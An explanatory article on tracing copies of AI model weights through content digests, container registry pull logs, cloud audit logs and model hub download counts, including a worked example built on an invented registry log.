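# Tracing where AI model weights have been copied and run

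## How model weights are stored, copied and run

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored as one or more large files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or pass it on. A single version can take up tens of gigabytes to several terabytes, according to *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026). This size slows copying but does not prevent it. According to AWS's *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS*, each new serving process for a large language model has to load 60 to 200 GiB from storage before it can answer its first request. A service that adds and removes these processes as demand changes therefore copies weights repeatedly as part of normal operation.

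Tracing weights means working out where copies went, where they are now and which machines have run them. A developer needs to know this after a theft, or after releasing a version that turns out to be faulty. An organisation ordered to delete a model has to find the copies first. A regulator may want to check that a restriction is being followed, such as a limit on where a model may run. Most of the records they use are kept for other purposes, such as debugging or access control, so they lack some of the information needed for tracing.

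### Hubs, registries and packaged models

Many sets of weights first become public on a model hub, a site for sharing models. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, has more than two million public models. Companies have often moved weights internally by less formal means. Qi and colleagues describe one-off download scripts, manual copying between storage buckets, and unsecured shared file systems.

A growing alternative is to store weights in a registry, a server that stores and distributes container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run). Registries already offer version histories, access control and logs. The Open Container Initiative, which writes the standard they follow, designed it to work with any type of content, so a registry can hold weights as readily as software.

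A packaged model consists of a manifest and some layers. The layers hold the content, usually one file each, so the weights fill one or several of them. The manifest is a short text file that lists the layers, along with a small configuration file that describes the model. Docker, a company that makes container software, gives the manifest of a small Gemma 3 model as an example. It lists three parts:

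| Part | Size in bytes | Digest (beginning) |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration (format, parameter count and so on) | 372 | sha256:22273fd2… |
| Layer holding the weights, as one file | 2,489,757,856 | sha256:09b370de… |
| Layer holding the licence text | 8,346 | sha256:a4b03d96… |

Each digest in the last column is a fingerprint computed from the content of the corresponding part. The manifest is also a file, so it has its own digest, which Docker's software uses as the model's ID.

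To fetch this model, a client (the program doing the downloading) specifies the registry, the repository within it (here "ai/gemma3"), and either a digest or a tag. A tag is a human-readable version label, such as "latest" or "v1.0". The registry normally returns the manifest first, and the client then requests each layer by its digest. The request for the model, together with any download that follows, is called a pull.

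Tools package model weights in different ways, and the packaging determines which digests a tracer has to look for. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Advancing AI model interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026) compares Docker's own format with the open ModelPack standard. The two formats label their parts differently, but ordinary registries accept both. RamaLama, a tool for working with models, instead wraps the weights in a tar archive inside an ordinary container image.

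### Why a trace starts from digests

For a file whose bytes are C, the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Spec* defines the digest as

D = algorithm + ":" + Encode(H(C))

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, normally SHA-256, and Encode writes its result as 64 hexadecimal characters. The function is collision-resistant, so nobody can in practice produce two different files with the same digest. A file whose full digest matches the one beginning 09b370de is therefore a bit-for-bit copy of that Gemma file, whatever its name. The person checking can confirm this without having the original file. The manifest also lists the file's size, so only files of exactly 2,489,757,856 bytes need to be hashed.

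A tag does not reliably identify one set of weights. According to ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard*, tags are mutable, so the same tag can point to different digests over time. Log entries for "latest" from March and June may refer to different weights, and only a history of the tag would show whether they do. File and repository names are even less reliable, because anyone can upload the same file under a new name without changing its digest.

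A digest identifies only an exact sequence of bytes, but people who ask about "the model" usually mean something broader than one exact file. VMware describes a typical case using TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The weights are downloaded from Hugging Face as a file of about 2.2 GB in the safetensors format. An engineer converts them to GGUF, a format that suits ordinary processors, producing a second file of about the same size. The engineer then quantises that file, storing each number less precisely to save space, which produces a third file of roughly 670 MB. The three files have unrelated digests, although the people using them consider all three to be TinyLlama.

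Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for some purpose, has the same effect. The change to each number may be tiny, but hashing treats a file as a single unit. *TensorDex* (2026) points out that one changed byte is enough to hide everything the file still shares with its earlier version. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) counted 447,457 fine-tuned models among the public language models on Hugging Face, or 99.64% of the total. Linking an altered copy to its parent takes other methods, such as comparing the numbers themselves.

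Some changes affect the package and leave the weights alone:

| What someone does | Digest of the weight file | Digest of the layer | Digest of the manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a tag to another version | same | same | same |
| Repackages the model with a different default setting | same | same | new |
| Wraps the same file in a tar archive | same | new | new |
| Converts, quantises or fine-tunes the weights | new | new | new |

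The situation in the second row is easy to create. Docker's packaging command can change a setting of an existing model, such as how much text it accepts at once, and produce a variant that contains the same weights. The third row applies to RamaLama's images. Docker's model format avoids that problem by storing each file raw and uncompressed, so identical files always give identical layers. The digest of the layer that holds the weights is therefore the SHA-256 hash of the weight file, and a tracer can compare it directly with the hash of a file on a disk.

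Even an unchanged package can show different digests in different places. In *Identify duplicate container images automatically when migrating to an Amazon ECR repository*, Yadav and Singla pulled a container image from a public registry, pushed it to a private one and pulled it back. The first pull reported a digest beginning f972d2 and the second reported one beginning 52db90, although the content was the same. The first digest belonged to an index, which lists manifests for different types of computer, while the push had sent only the manifest for one type. Compression can cause a similar mismatch, because some clients decompress layers when they pull them and recompress them when they push them.

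So a trace starts from a list of digests. It needs the hash of every weight file, the digest of every layer and manifest that has carried those files, and the same for each known converted or quantised version. The list should also mark which entries are weights, because a match on another entry may not be evidence of the model. The licence layer in the Gemma example will match in any package that includes the same licence text. A match on only some of the weight files may indicate a fine-tune, because large models often come as several files, and any file that fine-tuning leaves unchanged keeps the same digest.

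### From the origin to the accelerator

*Cloud Native AI Model Management with Harbor & Velero* (Tyagi, 2026) describes a set-up for running TinyLlama. Someone downloads the quantised file once from Hugging Face to a workstation and pushes it to a private registry running Harbor, a widely used registry program. Before a server starts, a small helper program pulls the file from Harbor onto a shared disk volume in the cluster, the group of machines that runs the organisation's workloads. The serving software, llama.cpp, then loads the file from that volume. This leaves copies on the workstation, in the registry, on the volume and in memory. Hugging Face is the origin, the place the organisation's first copy came from, and its records can show only the one download to the workstation.

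Each stop can leave its own record. On the workstation, the record depends on the tool used. Hugging Face's download library, which many other programs build on, keeps a cache, and Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* documents its layout. Each model gets a folder named after its repository. Inside, large files are named by their SHA-256 hash, and a small text file records which revision a branch or tag pointed to when the model was downloaded. An investigator can therefore often identify the model and version without hashing anything. However, a setting can move the cache elsewhere, and on Windows machines that do not support symbolic links the files keep their ordinary names.

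The Harbor registry logs the account name, time and version for every push, pull and deletion. Many clusters, however, use a pull-through cache, a local server that fetches a file from the origin once and answers later requests itself. Others use peer-to-peer distribution, in which the nodes (the individual machines of the cluster) pass pieces of a file to one another. Qi and colleagues give the example of 500 nodes fetching a 1 TB model through Dragonfly, a peer-to-peer system that spreads the first downloads across the nodes so that they do not all queue at the origin. In either case, the registry's log alone would be a poor guide to the number of copies. Any record of the other copies would be in the logs of the cache or the peer-to-peer system.

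On the node, the evidence is the model file itself. Most of these clusters use Kubernetes to place programs on machines. Kubernetes can now attach content from a registry directly to a running program, and its *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* lists this feature as stable since version 1.36. In the configuration that Qi and colleagues show, the node pulls the model only if it does not already have it. Several programs on one node can share the same copy, so one pull may supply many model servers.

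The last step loads the weights into the memory of an accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that does the computing. Deshmukh and Sethuraman (2026), in *Stream Model Weights to NVIDIA GPU (vLLM) from Azure Blob Storage*, timed two ways of loading phi-4, a Microsoft model of about 27 GiB, with the serving program vLLM. By default, vLLM downloads the files to the node's disk, which took about 113 seconds, and then reads them into the GPU, which took another 74. The alternative streams the weights from cloud storage straight into GPU memory, which took about 10 seconds, and never writes them to disk. vLLM's *Loading models with Run:ai Model Streamer* gives equivalent commands for Amazon's and Google's storage services. A model served this way may leave no registry record and no file on the node. The remaining records are the storage service's access log, if someone has switched it on, and vLLM's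 own log, whose loading entry in the phi-4 test gave the memory used (27.39 GiB) and the time taken (about 10 seconds) but no digest.

Weights can also remain in a computer's main memory after they are read from storage. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly started an 8-billion-parameter model, reading the weights from either a shared network file system or local storage. Start-up took about 11 seconds either way, because the node had kept the weights in main memory after the first read. An access log on the network storage could therefore record the first start but not the later ones.

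### Requested, transferred, stored, served

"The model was in that data centre" can mean at least four things: that someone there requested the model, that its bytes arrived, that a copy is on a machine there, or that a machine there loaded it and answered requests with it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of the first three can be true without the next, though people tend to conflate them.

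A request to a registry does not necessarily transfer any weights. The registry standard lets a client check whether a manifest or layer exists without downloading it. A client may also fetch only the manifest to read the model's description, or fetch it and find that it already has the layers. To show that weights were transferred, a tracer needs records of requests for the weight layers, and preferably a count of bytes sent that is close to the size in the manifest.

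A transfer does not always leave a stored copy. Streaming loads the weights into memory, and they are gone when the process ends. A download to disk leaves a file, but someone may have deleted it since. The transfer log records that a copy arrived on a certain date, but confirming whether one is there today requires inspecting the machine, its volumes and its backups.

A working copy of a model can also appear without a new pull from the registry, and this case is more troublesome for anyone relying on logs. In a demonstration, Tyagi backs up the cluster's storage along with the model file, deletes everything and restores it. On restart, the helper program finds the file in place and skips the registry, so the restored copy runs without a new pull. Carrying the model file into the building on a disk would have the same effect.

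Finding a stored copy of a model on a node proves that the node could have run the model, but not that it did. For example, Harbor can use Dragonfly to place a model on chosen nodes before the service expands, so that new servers start faster. If demand never rises, these copies may sit unused.

Loading and serving are the hardest to establish from records kept elsewhere, because so much of the activity stays inside the machine. *ServerlessT2I* (2026) replayed real traffic from an image-generation service and found that keeping the 15 most popular sets of weights in main memory left only 0.09% of requests needing remote storage. A count of storage reads would therefore have missed nearly all uses. A model can also be loaded without being in use. *Tangram* (2025) proposes leaving the weights of inactive models in spare GPU memory so that they can restart quickly. Evidence of serving therefore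 has to come from requests the server has answered. These usually carry a model's name, so the weakness of names as evidence applies here too.

Whether it matters most where a model's weights were copied, stored or run depends on who is asking. After a theft, a developer will care most about transfers, because a single completed copy outside its control does all the damage. An organisation ordered to remove a model has to deal with stored copies, including any that nobody has used in months. Recalling a faulty release mostly means finding what is being served now, though a stored copy can bring the fault back at the next restart. For a regulator, the answer depends on the wording of the rule, since a ban on exporting a model requires different proof from a ban on operating it.

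### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model, one whose weights are not released, can hash every version of the files before any copy leaves its control. It can also know, at least in principle, every place that is supposed to have a copy, so a match anywhere else shows that a copy is somewhere it should not be. Because hashes do not reveal the weights, the developer can share them with a cloud provider or an investigator without handing over the model. However, the hashes will not match a stolen copy once the thief has quantised it, and the thief keeps no logs for the developer to read.

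Almost all of this is reversed for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The digests are easy to get from the hub, but a match shows only that a machine holds a publicly available file. The download records belong to the hub, not the developer. The copy may also have come from a re-upload or from one of the many converted and fine-tuned versions. Wang and colleagues note that a significant share of the models on Hugging Face are in private repositories that outsiders cannot see. Nobody can list every place that has such a model, but an investigator can check whether a particular organisation or machine has it, starting with the organisation's own registries, caches and disks and working back towards the hub.

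## What a registry's pull records show

An organisation that runs its own registry can often find out which accounts requested a model, and when. A pull consists of several requests, and the first few transfer almost no data, so whether the records also show that the weights were copied depends on which requests the registry logs.

### The requests in a pull

A client must authenticate before it can pull a private model. In the usual exchange, as Docker describes it, the registry refuses the client's first request with status code 401 and a header that gives the address of a token server and the access required, such as permission to pull from one repository. The client logs in to the token server, receives a token and repeats its request with the token attached. A log entry from this stage shows that an account asked for access to a repository, but not which version the client wanted, because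 the permission covers the whole repository.

The next request is for the manifest. The client can run a version check by sending a HEAD request, which returns the manifest's digest without its content, and stop there if it already has that version. Otherwise it sends a GET request and receives the manifest. The next step depends on the type of manifest, as Red Hat explains. If the package comes in versions for several types of computer, the first GET returns an index, and the client sends a second GET for the manifest it needs. One pull can therefore leave two manifest entries with different digests, so a tracer who counts entries will overstate the number of pulls.

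The client then compares the manifest with what it has on disk and downloads the weights by sending one GET request for each missing layer.

Most clients request the manifest before the layers, but the Open Container Initiative allows them to retrieve content in any order. A client that already has the digest of a weight layer can request that layer directly, without requesting the manifest. A log search should therefore include layer digests as well as the model's name, tag and manifest digest.

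### Amazon's manifest and layer events

Amazon Elastic Container Registry (ECR) is the registry service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. CloudTrail, which logs requests to AWS services, is on from the day a customer opens an account, so tracing pulls from ECR does not require anyone to have set up logging beforehand. A pull can produce two types of event: BatchGetImage, which records the request for the manifest, and GetDownloadUrlForLayer, which records a request for a layer. According to AWS's reference page for GetDownloadUrlForLayer, a pull generates one such request for each layer that is not already in the client's cache, so a client that already has the whole image generates none.

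Each event includes the requester's identity, the time, the repository and a source address. In the sample pull event that AWS publishes, a user called Mary_Major requests the tag "latest" from a repository called "testrepo" at 17:23:20 on 15 April 2019. The event lacks a digest and the client's address, and a tracer would want both. Its address field contains the registry's own domain name, "ecr.amazonaws.com". This is probably because ordinary clients reach ECR through a proxy that AWS runs, and CloudTrail shows only a domain name for requests that come from AWS services. The sample event for creating a repository does contain an ordinary IP address. A tracer should make a test pull from a known machine to check what this field shows before relying on it.

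The push events can supply the missing digest. When someone uploads a version, CloudTrail records a PutImage event containing the whole manifest, with the digest and size of every layer. In the AWS samples, Mary_Major pushed "latest" to the same repository at 16:45:00, about 38 minutes before the pull, and the manifest's digest began with 98c8b060. If nobody moved the tag in between, the pull was for that version. An investigator can check this by looking for other PutImage events with the same tag, after sorting them by time because CloudTrail's files are in no particular order. Layer events do not require this lookup because each layer request includes the layer's digest.

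A layer event records that ECR issued a pre-signed URL, a temporary link to the layer's file in S3, Amazon's storage service. This doesn't prove a transfer, because the client downloads the file from S3 in a separate step and may lose its connection halfway or never use the link. The event has no byte count to confirm the download. Anyone who holds the link can use it until it expires, so the machine that downloaded the weights may not be the one that requested the link. Still, ordinary clients request a link because they are about to download, so a full set of events for the weight layers is strong evidence that the weights were transferred.

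The opposite case is a manifest request with no layer requests after it. Given AWS's rule about when layer events appear, this suggests that the client already had the layers or got them from somewhere else, such as another node. But some tools request a manifest just to read it, and a pull can fail after its first step. AWS also keeps events separately for each geographical region, so the tracer may be searching the wrong one. Earlier layer events from the same machine would support the inference, and the files on the machine would confirm it or rule it out.

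The same weights can also be in several repositories. ECR has an optional feature that lets a push reuse a layer the registry already stores, and CloudTrail records the reuse as a MountLayer event. CloudTrail logs each pull only under the name of the repository it came from. The layer's digest is the same in every repository, so searching all of them for the digest will find the pulls from each.

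### The last pull time

ECR also keeps a single date, lastRecordedPullTime, for each image or packaged model. It is part of the item's description, not the log, so it can be from before the log begins. It does not identify who pulled the item or how often.

The last-pull date is approximate because ECR refreshes it at least once every 24 hours, according to AWS's *ImageDetail*. The field gives the exact time of the last pull if clients pull a model once a day, but it may lag behind if they pull it every hour. A value of 10:00 on 3 May could mean that the last pull was as late as about 10:00 on 4 May. AWS's *Pull-time update exclusions* describes the field as changing on every pull, with some exceptions, but a tracer is safer assuming that it could be a day behind.

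Pulls by AWS Inspector, Amazon's security scanner, never change the last-pull date. Customers can also exclude pulls by up to 100 roles per account, where a role is a set of permissions that people or programs can take on. The feature exists because many organisations automatically delete images that nobody has pulled for a while, and routine pulls by scanners would keep old images looking active. AWS's *RegisterPullTimeUpdateExclusion* documents the command for adding an exclusion, which accepts individual users as well as roles.

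A scanner that pulls a model may still end up with a copy of the weights. Anyone able to use an excluded role can also pull a model without changing its date. An old date therefore shows only that no account outside the exclusion list has pulled the model recently. The tracer should get the list and search CloudTrail for pulls by the accounts on it. CloudTrail covers every request to ECR, so it should contain those pulls and the command that created each exclusion.

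### Docker Hub's usage report

Docker Hub, the public registry that Docker runs, gives its customers summaries instead of a log of individual requests. An account holder can have a usage report sent by email as a spreadsheet file. Docker lists these columns:

| Column | What it contains | Limit for a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Date and hour | the hour in which the pull took place | no minutes or seconds |
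| User name | the Docker account | several people or machines may share it |
| Access token name | the credential the client used | tokens from an ordinary sign-in have automatic names |
| IP addresses | every address used in that hour | no way to match one address to one pull |
| Repository and its privacy | name, and whether it is public or private | the same weights may be elsewhere under another name |
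| Tag | the version label | blank if the client asked by digest |
| Digest | the package's digest | changes if someone repackages the same weights |
| Version checks | number in that hour | no weights moved |
| Pulls | number in that hour | no count of bytes |

The token name is often the most useful column. If each automated system has its own token, readers can tell apart two systems that share an account. The address column shows less than it appears to. For example, a row with three addresses and five pulls does not show which address made which pull, or whether one of them made only a version check.

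Docker includes pulls from a private repository in the owner's usage report, so a developer can see who has fetched a private model. It assigns pulls from a public repository based on the email domain and organisations of the person who made them. If that person belongs to several organisations within one company, Docker assigns the pull to their personal account. The company's report could therefore miss some of the public models its staff have fetched, and it would need to ask those staff for their own reports.

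### What publishers see

Docker gives verified publishers and the open-source projects it sponsors a different set of reports. A developer who releases a model through Docker Hub would use these to see where it has gone. According to Docker's *Insights and analytics*, one report breaks pulls down by country, cloud provider, client software and tag, and counts the users who logged in and those who did not. Another lists particular companies by internet domain, with a guess at what each was doing with the image. Publishers can also download data with one row per pull, though each row gives only the date of the pull, not the time of day.

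Docker's row-by-row data gives publishers the domain associated with each IP address, but not the address itself. If the address belongs to a business, the domain is the company's. Otherwise, it belongs to an internet or hosting provider. On average, about 30% of pulls come from business addresses. For the rest, a publisher may learn that someone pulled the model from a large cloud provider, but not who was renting the machine. The country data is similarly limited because it shows where the request came from, and an engineer in one country can pull a model onto a rented server in another.

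The guess about use can be badly wrong for a trace. Docker starts from the client software. Docker Desktop and direct Docker commands suggest a developer's own machine ("Local Dev"). Build tools and registry mirroring suggest an automated pipeline for building and testing software ("CI/CD"). Kubernetes and similar systems suggest a live service ("Prod"). Docker then adjusts for location: if the request came from a cloud provider, "Local Dev" becomes "CI/CD" and "CI/CD" becomes "Prod". The effect on some typical pulls is as follows:

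| Who pulls the model | Label from the software | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer using a Docker command on a laptop | Local Dev | Local Dev |
| The same engineer on a rented cloud server | Local Dev | CI/CD |
| A mirror on the company's own hardware | CI/CD | CI/CD |
| The same mirror on a cloud server | CI/CD | Prod |

A mirror is a server that copies packages from another registry so that local machines can fetch them from nearby. It may never run the models it stores, but if it is hosted in the cloud, Docker's rules label its pulls as production use. Conversely, if a company fetches a model with a Docker command and serves it from its own hardware, the rules label the pull as local development. These labels are therefore poor evidence that anyone has run a model.

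Another report lists companies that pulled the publisher's image and a different image in the same week or month. If the other image is a serving program such as vLLM, the company is more likely to have run the model. This is still indirect evidence, since the company may have pulled the two images for unrelated projects.

Publishers also need to check how a report defines a pull. The usage report lists pulls and version checks in separate columns. In the publisher reports, the "PULLS" column is the sum of downloads and version checks, so the same activity can give a much larger number. Docker uses an algorithm to separate version checks from downloads by the order and timing of requests. A HEAD request for a tag counts as a version check if no other request follows it. Under the rules for the row-by-row data, the same request for a digest counts as a pull, even though the client already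 has all the layers. An automated system that refers to a model by digest, which is good practice, could therefore add a pull each time it checks for a copy it already has.

Public model hubs also publish download counts, and Hugging Face's follow rules of their own.

### When pull logging is off

ECR is unusual in logging pulls by default. Google's equivalent, Artifact Registry, can log each step of a pull under its own name: Docker-HeadManifest for a version check, Docker-GetManifest for the manifest and Docker-ServeBlob for a layer. Google Cloud's *Artifact Registry audit logging* classes all three as Data Access logs. According to *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, these are off by default for every Google Cloud service except BigQuery, a data-analysis product, because they can take up a lot of space.

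With the default settings, a registry records who creates a repository or changes who may read it, but not who uploads or downloads a model. Even with upload and download logging turned on, Google writes no audit entries for resources that anyone can read without logging in. The customer therefore has no audit trail for a repository that someone has made public by mistake, which is when one would be most useful.

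Google's standard role for viewing logs does not cover Data Access logs in their usual location, so an investigator also needs the Private Logs Viewer role. Without it, they could search for pulls, find none and wrongly conclude that none had occurred.

Google also offers platform logs, which customers have to switch on too. Google Cloud's *Access and use platform logs* includes a sample query that adds up the bytes sent to each client address over seven days and lists the ten largest totals. Those totals would help check whether roughly the full size of the weights left the registry, which ECR's events can't show. However, the page lists response sizes and client addresses only among the details for management requests, not for downloads. A test pull would show whether the logs also include those details for downloads.

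Microsoft's documentation describes two records of pulls from a registry on Azure, its cloud service. The first is a log that can include the caller's identity and address and the digest for each pull, but Azure does not collect or store it until the customer creates a diagnostic setting. The second is a count of all pulls from the registry in each minute, which Azure makes automatically. The count can show that someone pulled something at 03:12 on a Sunday, which may be enough to direct an investigator to other evidence, but not what was pulled or who pulled it.

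Azure lets a customer import a package directly from another registry, and it records the import in its general activity log, not with the pushes and pulls. A tracer who checks only the pull records could miss a second registry that holds the same model.

### How long the records last

| | Amazon ECR | Google Artifact Registry | Azure Container Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull logging by default | on | off | off, except for totals |
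| Entry for a manifest request | BatchGetImage | Docker-GetManifest | pull |
| Entry for a layer request | GetDownloadUrlForLayer | Docker-ServeBlob | no separate entry |
| Default retention | 90 days | 30 days, once logging is on | depends on where the customer sends the logs |

AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* gives the 90-day figure for ECR. Nobody can edit this history, so it is good evidence even if an intruder has taken over the account. It is awkward to search, though, because each search covers one account and one region and allows only one filter besides a date range. An organisation with ten accounts in four regions would have to search 40 histories. The volume can also be large. If 500 nodes each pull a 20-layer model directly from ECR, they generate 10,500 events, and a single download from the history holds at most 200,000.

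To keep events for longer, a customer has to set up a trail, which copies them to storage the customer controls, or an event data store, which also lets the customer search across accounts and regions. Either one records events only from the time the customer creates it. If the customer had neither before an incident, someone has to download the earlier events from the history before they expire.

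Google Cloud's defaults are less helpful for a trace. It keeps records of administrative changes for 400 days, which customers cannot shorten, but it keeps Data Access logs for only 30 days unless the customer chooses another period. An investigator tracing a model copied six months ago may be able to establish who had permission to read the repository then, but not who read it.

A search of the logs returns an empty list both when nobody pulled a model and when the records of its pulls have expired. Any statement that nobody pulled a model should therefore give the date on which the records begin. If the model was in the registry before then, the statement covers only part of its history. An investigation should start by exporting the existing logs, because under default settings the oldest day of records is deleted each day.

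### Accounts and addresses

Most pull records identify the client by an account, an address or both. Neither necessarily corresponds to one person or one machine.

Organisations commonly send traffic from many machines through one public address, so an outside registry records a whole office or cluster as a single client. On cloud-based development services, even unrelated customers can share an address. Docker warns of this for platforms including GitLab, CircleCI and Amazon's build service. Cloud providers also reassign addresses, so the customer who had an address in March may not be the one who has it in June. To identify the customer behind an address, an investigator needs the provider's records for the exact time of the request, which is harder when a log gives only the hour or the day.

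When a pull comes from inside the same cloud as the registry, the logged address can be more precise. Google Cloud records a virtual machine's external address if it has one. If it doesn't, Google Cloud records the internal address when the machine belongs to the same project or organisation as the registry, and only "gce-internal-ip" when it belongs to someone else. Requests between Google's own services appear as "private".

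Accounts have a similar problem, because clusters often pull everything through one service account (an account for software rather than a person). If 200 nodes share the account, its name in a log shows that some machine with that credential made the request, but the log alone may not show which node has the weights. AWS events can contain more detail, because a program that takes on a role opens a session, and the event includes the session's name. If each node or job has a distinctive session name, the tracer can tell them apart. Otherwise, the tracer can compare the time of the pull with the cluster's records of which nodes were starting programs then. A personal account is better evidence, but it still identifies a credential rather than a person, and thieves often use stolen credentials.

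When someone pulls a model without logging in, the registry records at most an IP address. Docker Hub allows such pulls from public repositories, up to 100 per IPv4 address every six hours. For IPv6, the limit applies to each /64 block of addresses, because one customer typically controls the whole block. These limits restrain heavy use but do little to stop someone from copying a model, which requires only one pull.

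### Reading a log line by line

Suppose a company discovers on 1 September that version v2 of its customer-support model is faulty, and wants to know where the model went. It pushed v2 to its own registry on 20 April. The weights fill one layer of 40 GB, with a digest beginning a91e. The registry logs every request and the number of bytes sent, and deletes entries after 90 days. Someone once opened the repository to pulls without a login for a demonstration and forgot to close it. A search for v2 and its digests finds these invented entries:

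| Time | Account | Address | Request | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June, 09:00 | build-bot | 203.0.113.12 | HEAD manifest, tag v2 | 0 |
| 4 June, 09:14 | cluster | 203.0.113.40 | GET manifest, tag v2 (digest 7c41…) | 1,210 |
| 4 June, 09:14 | cluster | 203.0.113.40 | GET layer a91e… | 40,000,000,000 |
| 4 June, 09:31 | cluster | 203.0.113.40 | GET layer a91e… | 40,000,000,000 |
| 18 June, 02:05 | cluster | 203.0.113.40 | GET manifest, digest 7c41… | 1,210 |
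| 2 July, 23:47 | none | 198.51.100.7 | GET layer a91e… | 11,200,000,000 |
| 20 August, 10:02 | j.ortiz | 192.0.2.80 | GET manifest, tag v2 (digest c3d8…) | 1,215 |
| 20 August, 10:02 | j.ortiz | 192.0.2.80 | GET layer a91e… | 40,000,000,000 |

At 09:00 on 4 June, the build system made a version check for v2, which proves that it could reach the repository. The check transferred no weights, and the entry does not show whether the build system already had a copy.

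At 09:14 and again at 09:31 on 4 June, the registry sent the full weight layer to the cluster's account, at the one address that all the cluster's nodes share. At least one machine there almost certainly received a complete copy. Two nodes may each have a copy, or one node may have failed to save the first download and tried again. The log cannot show which happened, or whether those nodes passed the weights on to others.

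On 18 June, a machine in the cluster requested the manifest but no layers. It probably already had the weights or got them from another node, perhaps when a program restarted in the night. The request is a good reason to inspect the cluster, but it does not prove that a further copy exists.

On 2 July, someone without an account asked for the weight layer directly. They never requested the manifest in the period the log covers, so they probably knew the digest already. The registry sent 11.2 GB, or 28% of the file. The connection may have failed, or the client may have been fetching the file in pieces, with the rest going to another address. The entry proves that an outsider obtained part of the weights. To learn more, the company would need the internet provider's help. It should also search the log for other partial downloads of the same layer.

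In the 20 August pull, the tag v2 leads to a different manifest, but the client downloaded the same weight layer as before. Someone had therefore repackaged the old weights, perhaps with a new setting, without replacing the faulty model. A search for the original manifest digest alone would have missed this pull. The credentials belong to an employee, Ortiz, and the address is outside the company's network. Ortiz may have been working from home, or someone else may have had the password. In either case, a full copy probably went to a machine that the company does not manage.

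The company can tell from these entries that full copies went to at least two places, the cluster and the machine that used Ortiz's account, and that part of the file went to a third. It cannot rule out other copies, because the log begins on 3 June, when v2 had already been available for 44 days. If the demonstration came first, v2 was available without a login for at least part of that time. ECR's events would have supported a weaker conclusion even for the period they cover, because they lack byte counts, and a partial download such as the one on 2 July would look the same as a complete one.

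## What download counts on public model hubs show

A model hub's download count is the number of requests for certain files. It shows roughly how much traffic a model attracts, but not how many copies exist, who has them or whether anyone has run them. Developers who release open-weight models often have to start a trace from this number because it is the only record most hubs make public.

### What Hugging Face counts

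Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for a few "query files". A repository may contain one set of weights split across dozens of files, or the same model in several formats, so counting every file would make one download look like many. The main query file is config.json, a small file that describes the model, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. Requests for the similar files config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml also count by default.

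The hub has different rules for counting downloads of some kinds of model. It counts every GGUF file, because each one is a complete model. For diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation, it counts model_index.json and any weight file in the repository's top folder, but not weight files in subfolders. Users of Hugging Face's forum described the same rules in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (June 2026).

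Both GET and HEAD requests for a query file count. Docker Hub's usage report lists version checks separately from pulls, but on Hugging Face a version check of config.json is a download like any other. Applied literally, the rules give these results:

| What someone does | Downloads counted | What arrives on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Loads a model for the first time, including config.json | 1, or 2 if the client sends HEAD before GET | the full weights |
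| Restarts the program ten times, with a version check of config.json each time | 10 | nothing new |
| Restarts it ten times in offline mode | 0 | nothing new |
| Downloads only the safetensors weight file, under the default rule | 0 | the full weights |
| Clones a repository with 12 GGUF versions of a model | 12 | 12 versions of one model |
| Copies the files from a colleague's disk | 0 | the full weights |

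Restarting a server can raise a model's download count without creating a new copy. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* explains that the client library contacts the hub even when the latest version of a file is already in the local cache. If a company has 50 servers that each restart four times a day and check config.json once per restart, they add 6,000 downloads in 30 days. Setting the library to offline mode stops these requests.

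The count also depends on the client's version. According to Hugging Face's July 2026 release notes, *pypi huggingface-hub 1.22.0*, the function that downloads whole repositories now stores the list of files on disk, so fetching a version already in the cache takes one request to the hub instead of one per file. That request looks up the current version and is not for a query file, so it probably isn't counted as a download. A model's download count could therefore fall because its users have updated their software.

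### Counts that are too high or too low

Automated software produces much of the download traffic. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OPT-125M, a small, dated language model that few people use but that vLLM's automated tests download repeatedly. In an extreme case, the counter for an audio model from MIT showed 758 million downloads in a month, an average of about 290 a second, and a user called llama-anon asked in *Report* whether it was broken.

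Hugging Face limits how much repeated requests can inflate its download counts for datasets, but not for models. It counts all the files that one IP address downloads from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*.

Undercounting is harder to notice than overcounting, because a low number looks like a lack of interest. The forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted* describes a publisher who found that the hub counted neither direct downloads of a weight file nor downloads through the Python library. The publisher then added a dummy config.yaml unrelated to the model, and the hub counted requests for that file.

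Even a repository with the right files can show zero downloads. Another thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, describes two models whose counts stayed at zero for months, although both included config.json and the publisher's script downloaded it. With help from Hugging Face's support staff, the publisher traced the problem to the tag "colpali", and the counts appeared after the tag was removed. The tag had probably made the hub count requests for a different library's query file. A tracer who finds a zero count should therefore check the repository's tags and files before concluding that nobody has the model.

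All-time download totals can also fall. Between 8 and 13 June 2026, the total for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 19,704,972 to 18,001,904. The total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, fell 10.4% over the same five days. Hugging Face staff called this a known issue they were working on. The public pages give only the current totals, so anyone using them as evidence should regularly save dated copies and treat a fall as a correction to the count.

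### What publishers and organisations can see

Publishers can get more detail about their own repositories if they pay for it. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes two kinds of record beyond the public counter:

| Record | Who can get it | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public counter | anyone | downloads in the last 30 days and since the repository began | dates, places and users |
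| Daily figures | publishers on a Team or Enterprise plan | downloads per repository per day | users, places and versions |
| Request-level export | publishers who buy an add-on to the Enterprise Plus plan | time, method, status code, hashed user or address, country, region or city, and client software | names, file names, versions and bytes sent |

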